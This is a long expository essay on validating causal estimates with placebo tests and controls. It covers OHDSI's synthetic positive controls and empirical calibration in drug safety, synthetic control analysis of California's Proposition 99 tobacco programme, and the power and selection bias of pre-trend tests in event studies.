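Known drug side effects make poor positive controls, as Schuemie explains in *Method Validity*, a chapter of OHDSI's handbook. Any particular comparison has few of them, and nobody knows their exact size. Doctors who know about a side effect also change the data by monitoring patients or not prescribing the drug to those at risk.

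OHDSI therefore makes synthetic positive controls. Researchers start with an unrelated pair, such as the blood thinner dabigatran and ingrowing nails. If 100 patients taking dabigatran had an ingrowing nail, adding 100 simulated cases among dabigatran users doubles the risk. The researchers assign the simulated cases according to patients' predicted risks, because real cases are concentrated in certain patients and random assignment would make the test too easy. They predict the risks with a model fitted to patients' records, in which an earlier fungal nail infection is one of the strongest predictors.

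In 2018 Schuemie and colleagues did this while repeating a study by Southworth and colleagues, which compared dabigatran with warfarin without adjusting for differences between patients. For ingrowing nails the estimated relative risk was 0.89, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.03, so the design passed the negative control. When the true relative risk for the same illness in the same patients was 4, the design underestimated it at 3.30, with an interval from 3.01 to 3.62, an error that the negative control had not revealed.

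To calibrate intervals with both negative and positive controls, the researchers let the bias change with the true effect. They model the average log estimate as a + b × true effect, where an unbiased method has a = 0 and b = 1, and let the spread change with the true effect too. The calibrated interval contains every true effect that could plausibly have produced the observed estimate under this model. They tested the method on two pairs of studies that had reached different results, using about 50 negative controls for each design and positive controls made from those negative controls. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true relative risk.

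| Study design | True risk 1, before | After | True risk 4, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southworth: dabigatran, no adjustment | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Graham: dabigatran, adjusted | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| Tata: antidepressants, case-control | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
| Tata: antidepressants, self-controlled | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

Southworth's published figures implied that dabigatran caused less than half as much gut bleeding as warfarin, while Graham and colleagues found 28% more with dabigatran. Calibration made the interval from the Southworth design much wider and barely changed the one from the Graham design. This reduced the conflict between the two studies, because the unadjusted Southworth result was less certain than it had appeared.

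OHDSI later built a benchmark of 200 unrelated pairs and 600 synthetic positive controls, and ran its standard methods on four large healthcare databases. Schuemie reports that most methods in most settings produced too many false positives and intervals that contained the true effect too rarely. The chapter concludes that if a published study has not tested its design this way, the true effect probably lies outside its 95% interval. Calibration brought the false positive rate and interval coverage back to their intended levels, but it often widened the intervals and caused more real effects to be missed.

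However, the synthetic cases are easier to handle than real ones because they depend only on what is in patients' records, which a study design can adjust for, while real cases also depend on things nobody recorded. The procedure also assumes that the database records illnesses equally accurately for simulated and real cases. A method can therefore recover every injected effect and still give a wrong estimate of a real one.

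### Whether the new question's bias resembles the others

OHDSI drops the requirement that each control share the confounders of the comparison it tests (U-comparability). Schuemie argues that nobody can know the full confounding structure of a drug and an illness, and that a control with exactly the same structure is unlikely to exist. A typical OHDSI study instead uses 50 to 100 varied controls, in the hope that together they represent the relevant biases. Each control should still have some potential for bias, so the last digit of a patient's social security number, for example, would not qualify.

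Empirical calibration replaces U-comparability with exchangeability, the assumption that the bias in the new study can be treated as another draw from the same distribution as the controls' biases. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) criticize that assumption in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*. Negative control drugs tend to be old because researchers need years of evidence to conclude that a drug does not cause a particular harm. Safety studies often concern new drugs, which doctors may prescribe to different patients and for different reasons. In one of their simulations, the controls had an average odds ratio of 3 while the drugs of interest had little bias, and calibration failed.

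In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016), Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues reply that no one would continue with a design whose controls averaged 3, and that real controls vary far more than the simulated ones. The second point is fair, but the first is weaker, since the controls in their own case-control analysis of bleeding averaged about 2.5, and researchers who never run controls cannot know that they should stop. *A plea to stop using the case-control design in retrospective database studies* repeated a published study of the acne drug isotretinoin and found that almost every unrelated drug had an odds ratio significantly above 1.

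The reply also cites the leave-one-out results, in which controls as different as ingrowing nails, allergic rhinitis and obsessive compulsive disorder could calibrate one another. Evidently, the method does not need every pair to have the same source of bias. But Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence this holds for pairs outside the set.

They argue that if exchangeability did fail, the calibrated p-value would most likely be too large, which they regard as a conservative error. This is plausible when the biases scatter widely in both directions, but not when nearly all of them point the same way, as in the case-control figures, where m = 0.90 and s = 0.35. Suppose the estimate for a new drug happens to be unbiased. If the drug is harmless, its odds ratio will be about 1, and calibration will give a p-value of about 0.01 and make it look protective. If the drug truly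 multiplies the risk by 2.5, calibration will give a p-value of about 1 and hide the harm, which is hardly a conservative error in drug safety. Two of the reply's five authors, Schuemie and Ryan, work for the drug company Janssen.

Simulations in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) show that calibration depends heavily on the choice of controls. With an unmeasured confounder, only 31% of ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect. Calibrating with five controls that shared the confounder, to varying degrees, raised this to 91%. Five controls that did not share it raised it to only 36%, and the intervals barely widened, so a researcher could not have detected the problem from the output. Adding controls helps when the new ones capture the missing bias, but using 30 unsuitable controls instead of five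 raised coverage by only one more percentage point.

The measured bias also depends on which controls researchers use. In 2014 Schuemie and colleagues calibrated Tata's self-controlled design with unrelated drugs and found that the typical unrelated drug appeared to double the risk of bleeding. In 2018 they paired the same class of antidepressants with unrelated illnesses, and the typical false increase in risk was about 7%. The data may also have differed, but the two figures cannot both be a fixed bias of the design.

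For new drugs, Schuemie and colleagues suggest using unrelated illnesses as controls. This avoids comparing new drugs with old ones, but a lack of evidence that a new drug causes some illness may only mean that nobody has looked. If some controls are real effects, they will inflate m or s and make other real effects harder to detect. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) models the controls as a mixture of valid and invalid ones and calibrates with the estimated distribution of the valid ones. A large estimate looks the same whether it comes from bias or from a real effect, so separating the two groups depends heavily on the shapes assumed for their distributions.

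### Adjusting for a single placebo result

Most studies have only one or two placebo tests, too few to estimate a distribution, and researchers usually treat the result as a pass or a fail. *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (August 2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses Miha Gazvoda's proposal to use the placebo result to partly correct the main estimate.

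Gelman contrasts the default in biomedical research, which is to subtract the placebo estimate in full, with the habit among economists of ignoring a placebo result that isn't significant. Full subtraction doubles the variance of the estimate when the two are equally precise, which is hard to justify if the placebo estimate is mostly noise. Ignoring the result discards information about a bias that may be real but too small for the test to detect.

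Suppose a training course appears to raise monthly wages by £10, and a placebo analysis shows an effect of £4, each with a standard error of £3. The placebo result is not significant. Suppose also that both analyses share the same bias, and that biases in studies of this sort average zero with a standard deviation s of £3. The best estimate of the bias is then the placebo result multiplied by a weight:

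weight = s² / (s² + SE²) = 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5

| Use of the placebo result | Estimated effect | Standard error or deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | £10 | £3.0 |
| Subtract half | £8 | £3.7 |
| Subtract all of it | £6 | £4.2 |

The £3.0 in the first row is too small because it is calculated as if there were no bias. If earlier studies suggested larger biases, or if the placebo estimate were more precise, the weight would be closer to 1. The weight should be lower if the two analyses share only some of their bias.

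It is hard to know s. Gelman takes the model from an experiment on chickens that had enough internal replication to estimate the right adjustment from the data. A one-off study needs prior information, and he says he has no good examples of how to supply it. A set of drug safety controls provides the replication that a single placebo test lacks, as long as their biases are exchangeable with the bias in question.

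An economist commenting on the post objected that if researchers use a placebo result to correct an estimate instead of to check it, they assume that the two biases match, and that assumption needs its own test. A researcher who subtracts a difference in trends from before a policy would have to show that the same correction works in a still earlier period, and so on. Leave-one-out calibration is one such test, but only for questions whose answers the researchers already believe they know.

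## California's tobacco programme: pre-period fit and placebo states in synthetic control

Drug safety researchers can check a study design against dozens of drug-outcome pairs with no causal link. A researcher studying one state's law has only one treated case, but can use states that did not pass the law as controls.

In November 1988, Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for anti-smoking education and advertising. Cigarette sales per person then fell sharply, but they had been falling in California since around the end of the 1970s, at first while sales elsewhere were still rising. By 1988, sales per person were about 27% higher in the rest of the country, so a simple comparison with the national average would count a difference that existed before the law as an effect of the law.

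In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) compared California with a "synthetic California", a weighted average of other states that follows almost the same path as California until 1988. Researchers have since used the method more than 5,000 times, according to *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026).

### Building a synthetic California

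The states that can contribute to the average are called donors. In the simplest version of the method, set out in *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (2026), the researcher looks for the weights that best reproduce the treated state's outcomes in the years before the treatment:

minimise the sum over those years of (Y − w₁X₁ − w₂X₂ − … − wⱼXⱼ)²

subject to every w ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + … + wⱼ = 1

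Y is the treated state's outcome in a given year, and the Xs are the donors' outcomes that year. The estimated effect in any later year is the treated state's outcome minus the weighted average of the donors' outcomes, with the weights unchanged.

Here is an invented example with three donors, in packs of cigarettes per person:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (after the law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
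| Treated state | 110 | 105 | 98 | 75 |
| Donor A | 100 | 96 | 88 | 80 |
| Donor B | 140 | 132 | 128 | 120 |
| Donor C | 200 | 210 | 190 | 180 |

The best weights are 75% on A, 25% on B and nothing on C, which reproduce the first three years exactly.

| Weights on A, B and C | Sum of squared errors, years 1–3 | Synthetic state in year 4 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 4,419 | 127 | −52 |
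| 100%, 0, 0 | 281 | 80 | −5 |
| 50%, 50%, 0 | 281 | 100 | −25 |
| 75%, 25%, 0 | 0 | 90 | −15 |

The second and third rows have equally poor fits in the early years, yet one estimate is five times the other. The method also cannot reproduce donor C from the other states, because the weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, which keeps a synthetic state within the range of its donors.

Abadie and colleagues matched California on seven predictors of smoking instead of on every year's sales. Each predictor gets an importance weight, v, and the state weights minimise the sum of v × (California's value − synthetic California's value)². They chose the values of v that brought synthetic California's cigarette sales closest to California's from 1970 to 1988.

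The donor pool excludes four states that started their own tobacco programmes, seven that raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia. Of the 38 remaining states, only five received any weight: Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%).

| Predictor | California | Synthetic California | Average of 38 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs per person, 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
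| Packs per person, 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| Packs per person, 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |
| Price per pack (cents) | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Beer per person (gallons) | 24.3 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| Aged 15–24 (%) | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| Income per person (log) | 10.08 | 9.86 | 9.86 |

Synthetic California closely matches the real state except on income, which is about 20% lower in the synthetic version. The procedure gave income almost no importance because it added little to the prediction of sales once the other predictors were included.

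From 1989 to 2000, annual cigarette sales in California averaged almost 20 packs per person below those in the synthetic control, a reduction of about 25%. The gap grew to 24 packs in 1997 and 26 in 2000. An earlier study used a regression on smoking in the rest of the country and estimated the 1997 effect at about 14 packs. Its comparison included states such as Massachusetts that had copied California's policy, which probably explains part of the difference.

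### Fit before the law

The law should have had no effect on smoking before it passed, unless smokers stockpiled cigarettes in anticipation. Any gap between California and synthetic California in those years is therefore an error. The mean squared error from 1970 to 1988 was about 3, so synthetic California was typically off by less than two packs. Abadie and colleagues say that if it had been far off, they would have attributed much of the later gap to poor fit as well.

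Synthetic control chooses weights that make the pre-period error small, so a small error is weaker evidence than an equally accurate forecast would be. A placebo date lets the researcher test a forecast. The researcher pretends that the law passed earlier, say at the end of 1980, chooses weights using only the data up to then, and checks whether synthetic California still follows the real one through 1988. The true effect in those eight years is zero, and data from those years do not affect the weights.

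Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, describes a similar split to choose the importance of each predictor, using the early years for training and the later ones for validation. Such a split leaves a shorter series to fit. With a placebo date of 1980, the weights would be based on 11 years of data instead of 19, so a poor forecast might not mean that the full study is unsound.

Some researchers drop early years that their synthetic control cannot match. Pickett and colleagues suggest treating this as a failed placebo test, because the model evidently cannot predict the treated unit's outcomes across all the available data.

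### Placebo states and the error ratio

Even a well-fitted synthetic state will eventually diverge from the real one. To find out how far, Abadie and colleagues treated each of the 38 donor states in turn as if it had passed the law in 1988. Each time, they moved California into the donor pool, built a synthetic version of the placebo state and measured the gap between the two after 1988.

Several states had no good synthetic version. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales in every year before the law, like donor C in the example, and its mean squared error was 3,437, which means that its synthetic version was typically off by almost 60 packs. A large gap after 1988 in such a state says nothing about how far a well-fitted state would drift. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with stricter and stricter limits on the error before 1988:

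| Largest error allowed before 1988 | Placebo states left | California's gap after 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times California's | 34 | About the most unusual |
| 5 times California's | 29 | Clearly the most unusual in almost every year |
| 2 times California's | 19 | By far the most negative |

Dropping the poorly fitted states makes California stand out more, but it also leaves fewer states for comparison. With 19 placebo states, a state picked at random would rank first one time in 20.

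To avoid choosing a limit, Abadie and colleagues also divided each state's error after the law by its error before:

ratio = mean squared gap after 1988 / mean squared gap up to 1988

California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. The p-value is the share of these states, including California, with a ratio at least that high, so it is 1/39, or 0.026.

Like Fowler and Hall's reanalysis of the shark attacks, the placebo-state comparison tests a distributional assumption, not whether the estimate is biased. If California differed from its donors in some way that only mattered after 1988, that difference would make its ratio high, and the placebo states would not reveal the bias.

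### Leaving out a donor

Utah makes up a third of synthetic California. If something unusual had raised smoking in Utah by 30 packs per person in the 1990s, synthetic California would have risen by ten, and half of the estimated average effect would be an error. Researchers can check how much the estimate depends on any one donor by leaving out each in turn and recalculating the weights. If the estimate changes a great deal without Utah, it relies on the assumption that nothing unusual affected smoking there in the 1990s.

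Re-estimating the effect without Utah is a sensitivity check rather than a placebo test, because the correct estimate is unknown. It can also miss a problem that affects several donors at once. For instance, tobacco companies might have moved advertising money from other states to California to fight the new programme. That would have lowered smoking in all the donor states and led the study to understate the law's effect. Higher taxes may also have led people to smuggle cigarettes into California, which would make sales fall by more than smoking did. Abadie and colleagues argue that smuggling would have had to be massive to explain their estimate.

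### What the rank test assumes

The p-value of 0.026 is the probability that California would rank first by chance if each of the 39 states had been equally likely to pass the law. Abadie and colleagues call this condition "rather restrictive". It is plausible for some events, such as earthquakes within a small region, but California's voters chose Proposition 99. Smoking in the state was already low and falling, and people who are turning against smoking are probably more likely to vote for a tobacco tax.

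If some states were more likely than others to pass the law, the test can weight each state by its probability of passing it. The p-value for the state with the largest ratio is then the probability that this state would be the treated one. If California had a 10% chance of being the treated state, its p-value would be 0.10, however large its ratio. The result would stop being significant at the 5% level if California had been about twice as likely as the average state to pass the law.

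Abadie and colleagues offer a looser interpretation that does not require random assignment. They say the test is still informative if, without the law, California's gap would not have been unusual compared with the other states' gaps. The placebo states provide the comparison, but they cannot establish that this condition holds.

### Small numbers of states

Because the ranking includes the treated unit, the p-value can't be lower than one divided by the number of units. Abadie and Gardeazabal's original application of the method estimated the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country and had only 17 regions. The lowest possible p-value was 1/17, or 0.059, so no effect could have been significant at the 5% level. With 39 states, ranking first gives California a p-value of 0.026. A single placebo state with a higher ratio would have raised it to 0.051, just above the usual 5% threshold.

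A common shortcut is to leave the treated unit out of the count, which gives California a p-value of zero. With 17 regions and a 5% threshold, however, this would produce false positives 5.9% of the time. Lei and Sudijono (2025), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, propose a finer measure, the leave-two-out test, which they compare to a tournament:

1. Put the treated state in a group of three with two other states.
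2. Build a synthetic version of each of the three, using only the states outside the group as donors.
3. Calculate the three error ratios. The state with the highest ratio wins.
4. Repeat this for every possible pair of other states. The p-value is the share of groups in which the treated state does not win.

With 39 states there are 703 such groups, so the p-value can take hundreds of values instead of 39. California's p-value was 0.024, so it lost about 17 of its 703 matches. The test works because each match has at most one winner, so only a few states can win nearly all of theirs. If the law had no effect and every state was equally likely to pass it, the treated state would be unlikely to be one of those few.

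The leave-two-out test's guarantee is approximate. Lei and Sudijono prove that, for studies of the usual size, its false positive rate is no higher than the shortcut's, and in simulations it was lower. The simulations used random samples of 30 states from the tobacco data, excluding California, and a 2% threshold, which the ordinary test can never reach with 30 states. The leave-two-out test gave false positives less than 2% of the time. It detected large effects more often than the shortcut did, and medium-sized effects slightly less often.

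The new test still assumes that all states were equally likely to be treated, but Lei and Sudijono also calculate how far that assumption can fail before the result loses significance. They let each state's probability differ from 1/39 by up to some factor in either direction and take the worst case. The result for California remains significant at the 5% level until the factor reaches about 1.4, which allows probabilities from 1.8% to 3.6%. Lei and Sudijono regard this as robustness to moderate confounding. It seems a fairly small margin for California, which adopted the country's first large modern tobacco programme.

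### When a good fit misleads

The reason to trust a good fit comes from a model in which each state has unmeasured traits, such as how much its people worry about their health, whose influence on smoking changes from year to year. A weighted average of donors that follows California through many such changes probably has about the same traits, so it should keep following California afterwards. Difference-in-differences makes the stronger assumption that the influence of these traits stays constant.

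This reasoning fails when there are few years and many donors. Pickett and colleagues give an extreme example with a single year of data before the treatment. The treated unit's outcome averages 1, every donor's averages 0, and all vary randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1. With enough donors, the procedure will find a perfect match by picking some that happened to have a high year. In the following years, those donors return to an average of 0 while the treated unit still averages 1, so the estimated effect averages 1 when the true effect is 0. Abadie and colleagues' upper bound on the bias likewise shrinks with more pre-treatment years and grows with the number of donors and the size of the random shocks.

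Pickett and colleagues also tested whether pre-treatment fit predicts accuracy in more realistic data. They simulated part-time employment in American states, based on the years around the start of Alaska's annual cash payment to residents, with 50 periods before the payment and 50 after. They added an effect of known size to Alaska, which makes each dataset a positive control. In one scenario, the rank correlation between the pre-treatment error and the error in the estimated effect was a moderate 0.45 for the standard method and 0.04 for a related method. Across all methods and scenarios, the correlation was often close to zero or negative.

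A researcher who tried nine methods and kept the one with the best fit would most often have picked the most accurate, but the third most common result was picking the least accurate. Some estimates fit almost perfectly but had larger than average errors. The simulations are all based on one policy, so these figures may not apply in other settings, but they show that overfitting is not limited to very short series.

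*Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* (Ferman and Pinto, 2019) shows that if the fit is imperfect and unmeasured confounders influence which unit gets the treatment, the estimate is generally biased, even with an unlimited number of earlier years. As a partial remedy, Ferman and Pinto allow a constant gap between the synthetic and treated units instead of requiring their levels to match. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) describes another approach, which also puts weights on the earlier years, favouring those that best predict the donors' later outcomes.

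Checks on the years before a law, including the pre-trend tests economists use when many places change a policy, cannot detect anything that happened after the law. McClelland and Gault (2017), in *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy*, point out that Californians approved another tobacco measure, Proposition 10, which added a 50-cent tax per pack in 1999. Abadie and colleagues had excluded donor states for tax increases of that size, but kept 1999 and 2000 in their estimate for California. The estimate of 26 packs for 2000 therefore reflects both laws.

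This probably doesn't overturn the main finding, because the gap had already reached 24 packs by 1997. Placebo states offer some protection against later shocks, since they show how often other states diverge for unrelated reasons. They help little with this one, though, because the states with large tax increases had been removed from the group.

### Choosing among specifications

Researchers can choose a synthetic control before they look at any post-treatment outcomes, which Abadie and colleagues consider one of the method's strengths. In practice, the later data are usually available from the start, and researchers don't agree on which earlier outcomes to match. Some studies use every pre-treatment year, some use the average of those years, and some use two or three selected years.

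Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, measured how much the freedom to choose a specification matters. They simulated 10,000 datasets with 20 units and no treatment effect, and analysed each one with seven common specifications. Each specification on its own gave a significant result in the intended 5% of datasets. With 12 periods before the treatment, at least one of the seven was significant in about 14% of datasets, compared with the 30% expected if the seven had been independent. With 400 earlier periods, the figure was still 13% to 14.5%. In real American data on wages and employment, with 12 earlier periods, it ranged from 13% to 26%.

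Requiring a good pre-treatment fit did not reliably help. When outcomes follow a strong trend, nearly every specification fits well, so the requirement rules out very little. When a good fit is rare, the treated unit qualifies only if its pre-treatment error is tiny. That error is the denominator of the ratio used to rank the units, and the placebo units do not have to meet the same standard, so the treated unit ranks first too often.

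Ferman and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is to drop specifications that match only on the average pre-treatment outcome or on the outcome in a few selected years. In simulations where only one donor was a true match for the treated unit, matching on the average put more than 80% of the weight on the wrong donors, and matching on three years put more than 45% on them, compared with 23% to 32% for the other specifications. Dropping these two specifications considerably reduced false positives when there were many pre-treatment periods, but did not eliminate them. The original California study matched on smoking in three selected years, which is the kind of specification they advise against, although it also used other predictors.

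The second remedy is to report several specifications, but readers then need a rule for combining them. Counting a result as significant if any specification is significant brings back the original problem, while requiring all of them to be significant lowers the false positive rate below 1% and makes real effects hard to detect. The third remedy is therefore a single test that averages each unit's error ratio across the specifications and ranks the units by that average.

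Ferman and colleagues tried this on California and on two cases from a study of how oil and gas discoveries affect national income, with 14 specifications for each.

| Case | Results of the separate specifications | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea, oil and gas | All 14 significant at 5% | 0.031 |
| Ecuador, oil and gas | 2 of 14 significant | 0.308 |
| California, tobacco | p-values from 0.026 to 0.077 where the fit was good | 0.077 |

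All 14 specifications for Ecuador fitted reasonably well, so a researcher could have published one of the two significant results with a graph showing a good fit in the earlier years. For California, a combined p-value of 0.077 means that two placebo states had a higher average ratio. Ferman and colleagues still count the effect as significant, which it is at the 10% level but not at 5%. The specifications that fitted well gave effects of similar size, so California's first place in the ranking is less secure than the estimated effect.

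Other advice on specifications conflicts with theirs. McClelland and Gault recommend matching on a few earlier outcomes that capture the trend, because matching on the outcome in every year makes all the other predictors irrelevant. Pickett and colleagues would generally keep relevant predictors even when leaving them out improves the fit. In their simulations, including predictors reduced bias substantially when it also improved the fit, while leaving them out helped only slightly in the other cases.

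They also found that the result can depend on which population group a study omits from its predictors, a choice few researchers would think to report. When a study matches on the shares of people in different age or education groups, researchers usually omit one group because the shares must add up to 100%. Which group they omit makes no difference in an ordinary regression, but in a synthetic control it can change the importance of every predictor, and therefore the donor weights. Across 60 possible choices of omitted groups, the standard deviation of the estimated effect ranged from about 5% to 55% of the standard deviation of the outcome, depending on the scenario and the software settings. Pickett and colleagues recommend a method that the choice doesn't affect or, failing that, keeping all the groups in.

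## Published event studies: what passing a pre-trend test proves

In synthetic control, a researcher builds a comparison state that tracks the treated one. Difference-in-differences is simpler and more common. The researcher takes an existing comparison group, which may start at a different level, and assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Economists call this identifying assumption parallel trends.

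Suppose a state lowers its speed limits and its neighbours do not. These invented figures give road deaths per million people:

| Year | State with the new limits | Neighbours | Gap | Gap minus the baseline gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third year before | 130 | 99 | 31 | +1 |
| Second year before | 127 | 98 | 29 | −1 |
| Last year before (baseline) | 126 | 96 | 30 | 0 |
| First year after | 119 | 94 | 25 | −5 |
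| Second year after | 115 | 93 | 22 | −8 |

In the first year after the law, deaths per million people fell by seven in the state and by two among its neighbours, so the estimated effect is five fewer deaths per million. The last column gives the same calculation for every year. An event-study plot shows that column as points with confidence intervals, so readers can see whether the gap was already changing before the law.

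The estimates for the years before the law (+1 and −1 here) are placebo estimates, which economists call leads. A study passes the usual pre-trend test if none of its leads differs significantly from zero.

As with synthetic control, passing a pre-trend test cannot rule out a later shock. If the state also hired more traffic police in the year it lowered its limits, the estimate would be wrong even if all the lead coefficients were zero.

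Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) apply the method to American divorce laws in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*. Between 1969 and 1985, many states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. A single before-and-after comparison shows only 0.22 fewer divorces per 1,000 people, with a standard error of 0.16. The event study shows about 0.3 more divorces per 1,000 people in the first seven years and about 0.4 fewer in the long run, perhaps because the laws let a backlog of unhappy couples divorce. The estimates for the years before the reforms (the leads) rarely exceed 0.1, which suggests that divorce rates in the reforming states were not already following a different trend.

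An event study cannot reveal a steady drift if every state in the data eventually changes its law. The researcher then has to fix a second point at zero as well as the baseline, and the choice of that point tilts the whole plot. When Abadie, Angrist and colleagues dropped the states that never changed their laws, the divorce estimates rotated around the baseline year depending on which second point they fixed. With those states included, the choice made no visible difference.

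### How large a drift the usual test misses

Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, calculated how much bias a pre-trend test could miss in published work. Roth searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with an event-study plot. He excluded 43 because their data were unavailable and 15 for other reasons, such as missing standard errors, leaving 12. All 12 plotted a confidence interval for each lead, but none discussed how large a drift its data could rule out. Three had at least one significant lead.

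For each paper, Roth kept the number of periods and the precision of the original estimates, and assumed that the two groups drifted apart by a constant amount each period. He set the drift so that the pre-trend test would detect it 50% of the time or, in a second calculation, 80% of the time. He then calculated how often the paper's 95% confidence interval for the average effect would exclude the true effect, which should happen 5% of the time.

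| Drift | Samples counted | Lowest miss rate of the 12 papers | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught half of the time | All | 9% | 45% | 76% |
| Caught half of the time | Only those that pass | 9% | 43% | 87% |
| Caught 80% of the time | All | 14% | 80% | 98% |
| Caught 80% of the time | Only those that pass | 25% | 82% | 100% |

In the most extreme case, a drift that the test would catch only half the time produced a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect. Nobody knows whether the groups in these papers drifted apart, so all 12 papers may be right. But their clean plots are weak evidence that they are, because many of the plots would have looked just as clean if the estimate were seriously biased.

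Roth gives two reasons for caution about these figures. If journals favour papers without significant leads, the sample will contain too many papers with weak tests. The calculation also assumes a linear drift. An accelerating drift is harder to detect, because it is small before the treatment and large afterwards, while a drift that levels off is easier to detect and biases the estimate less. More years of earlier data help against a steady drift but not against a recent problem. In a study of COVID-19 cases, for example, researchers would learn very little from parallel trends before 2019.

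### Why bias can be larger among studies that pass

When the treated and comparison groups have different underlying trends, estimates from samples that pass the pre-trend test can be more biased than estimates from samples that fail it, because the pre-treatment coefficients and the estimated effect are measured against the same baseline.

Take one year before the baseline and one year after it. The treated group gains 3 on the comparison group every year, and the policy does nothing. Each year's gap also contains independent random noise, e, with a standard deviation of 1:

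gap in the year before the baseline = −3 + e₋₁

gap in the baseline year = e₀

gap in the year after the baseline = 3 + e₁

Subtracting the baseline gap from the other two gives the lead and the estimated effect:

lead = −3 + e₋₁ − e₀

estimated effect = 3 + e₁ − e₀

Both estimates have a standard error of √2, so the lead is significant if it is more than 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 from zero. Since the lead averages −3, the test detects the drift about 56% of the time. By symmetry, the useless policy also appears to have a significant effect about 56% of the time.

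A sample passes when its lead happens to be closer to zero than usual, which requires e₋₁ − e₀ to be high. Among the 44% of samples that pass, the lead averages about −1.72 instead of −3, a shift of 1.28. The two noise terms vary equally, so each accounts for half of the shift on average: e₋₁ is about 0.64 too high and e₀ about 0.64 too low. A baseline that is too low hides the rise before it and exaggerates the rise after it:

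average estimate among passes = 3 + 0 − (−0.64) ≈ 3.6

The samples that fail the pre-trend test average about 2.5. Among those that pass, the useless policy appears significant about 75% of the time, compared with 56% across all samples.

Roth derives the general formula:

bias after a pass = ordinary bias + (covariance of effect and lead / variance of lead) × average shift in the lead

Here the covariance is 1, from the shared e₀, and the variance is 2, so the extra bias is half of 1.28, or 0.64. With several leads, a set of regression coefficients replaces this ratio of covariance to variance. Roth proves that passing makes the bias worse if the drift always runs in the same direction and the noise is equally large in every period. If trends are parallel, selecting the studies that pass causes no bias, because leads that are too high and leads that are too low are equally likely to fail.

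In the 12 published papers, with a drift that the test would catch half the time, the median extra bias from selecting on a pass was about 51% for the effect in the first period and 12% for the average over all later periods. The bias from the drift keeps growing after the treatment, but the extra bias doesn't necessarily grow with it. In two papers, selection reduced the bias of the average effect. Low power is therefore a much bigger problem than selection for long-run averages, which is also why the median miss rates in the table barely change after a pass.

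### Whether testing does more good than harm

A pre-trend test can make the surviving biased studies worse, but it also removes many biased studies. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues work out when the second effect is larger. If θ is the share of studies with a drift, testing reduces average bias when:

bias after a pass × (1 − power) / [(1 − power) × θ + (1 − size) × (1 − θ)] < ordinary bias

Using the numbers from the example, with a power of 56%, a size of 5%, an ordinary bias of 3 and a bias of 3.6 after a pass, the average bias is as follows:

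| Share of studies with a drift | Average bias, all studies | Average bias, studies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 82% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Testing is harmful only when more than about 82% of studies have a drift. Most of the studies that pass in such a field are biased too, so the test cannot do much good.

Abadie, Angrist and colleagues also simulated divorce rates in 48 states over 41 years, giving half of the simulated studies a steady drift. Discarding the studies that failed a pre-trend test reduced the bias in the event-study estimates, and they conclude that testing is usually worthwhile. The simulation also shows how much depends on the way a researcher tests the 14 leads:

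| Test | Sound studies that fail | Drifting studies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each lead separately | 43% | 76% |
| All leads together, usual standard errors | 15% | 50% |
| All leads together, bootstrap | 5% | 31% |

Readers who scan a plot for an interval that misses zero are roughly testing each lead separately. With 14 leads, at least one interval will often miss zero by chance. A joint test widens the intervals until they have a 95% probability of covering the true values for all the leads at once. This test still rejected 15% of sound studies instead of 5%, because the standard errors (clustered by state, as is usual) were too small. Estimating the cut-off with a bootstrap, which repeatedly and randomly flips the signs of the regression errors, fixed this but detected fewer than a third of the drifting studies.

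A newer estimator compares later years with the average of all earlier years instead of with the last year before the law. Its estimates were mostly more biased than those from the ordinary regression, even after the test, because a steady drift has longer to build up when the baseline is earlier.

They advise plotting intervals that cover all the leads at once and pooling the most distant years. The eight most distant leads in the divorce data come from South Dakota alone, the last state to reform. They also compare the leads' intervals with the size of the estimated effects. In the divorce study, the intervals around the nearer leads exclude values as large as many of the short-run effects, which is a more demanding standard than including zero. The long-run fall in divorce is noisier and only marginally significant.

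### Significant effects and insignificant leads

Another of Gelman's objections to ignoring insignificant placebo results is that the difference between a significant and an insignificant result may not itself be significant.

Suppose a study with the same noise as in the example finds an effect of 4 and a lead of −2. Both have a standard error of 1.41, so the effect is significant and the lead is not. But if the groups were already drifting apart by 2 a year and continued to, drift would account for 2 of the 4. The remaining effect of 2 would have a standard error of about 2.4, so it would be far from significant.

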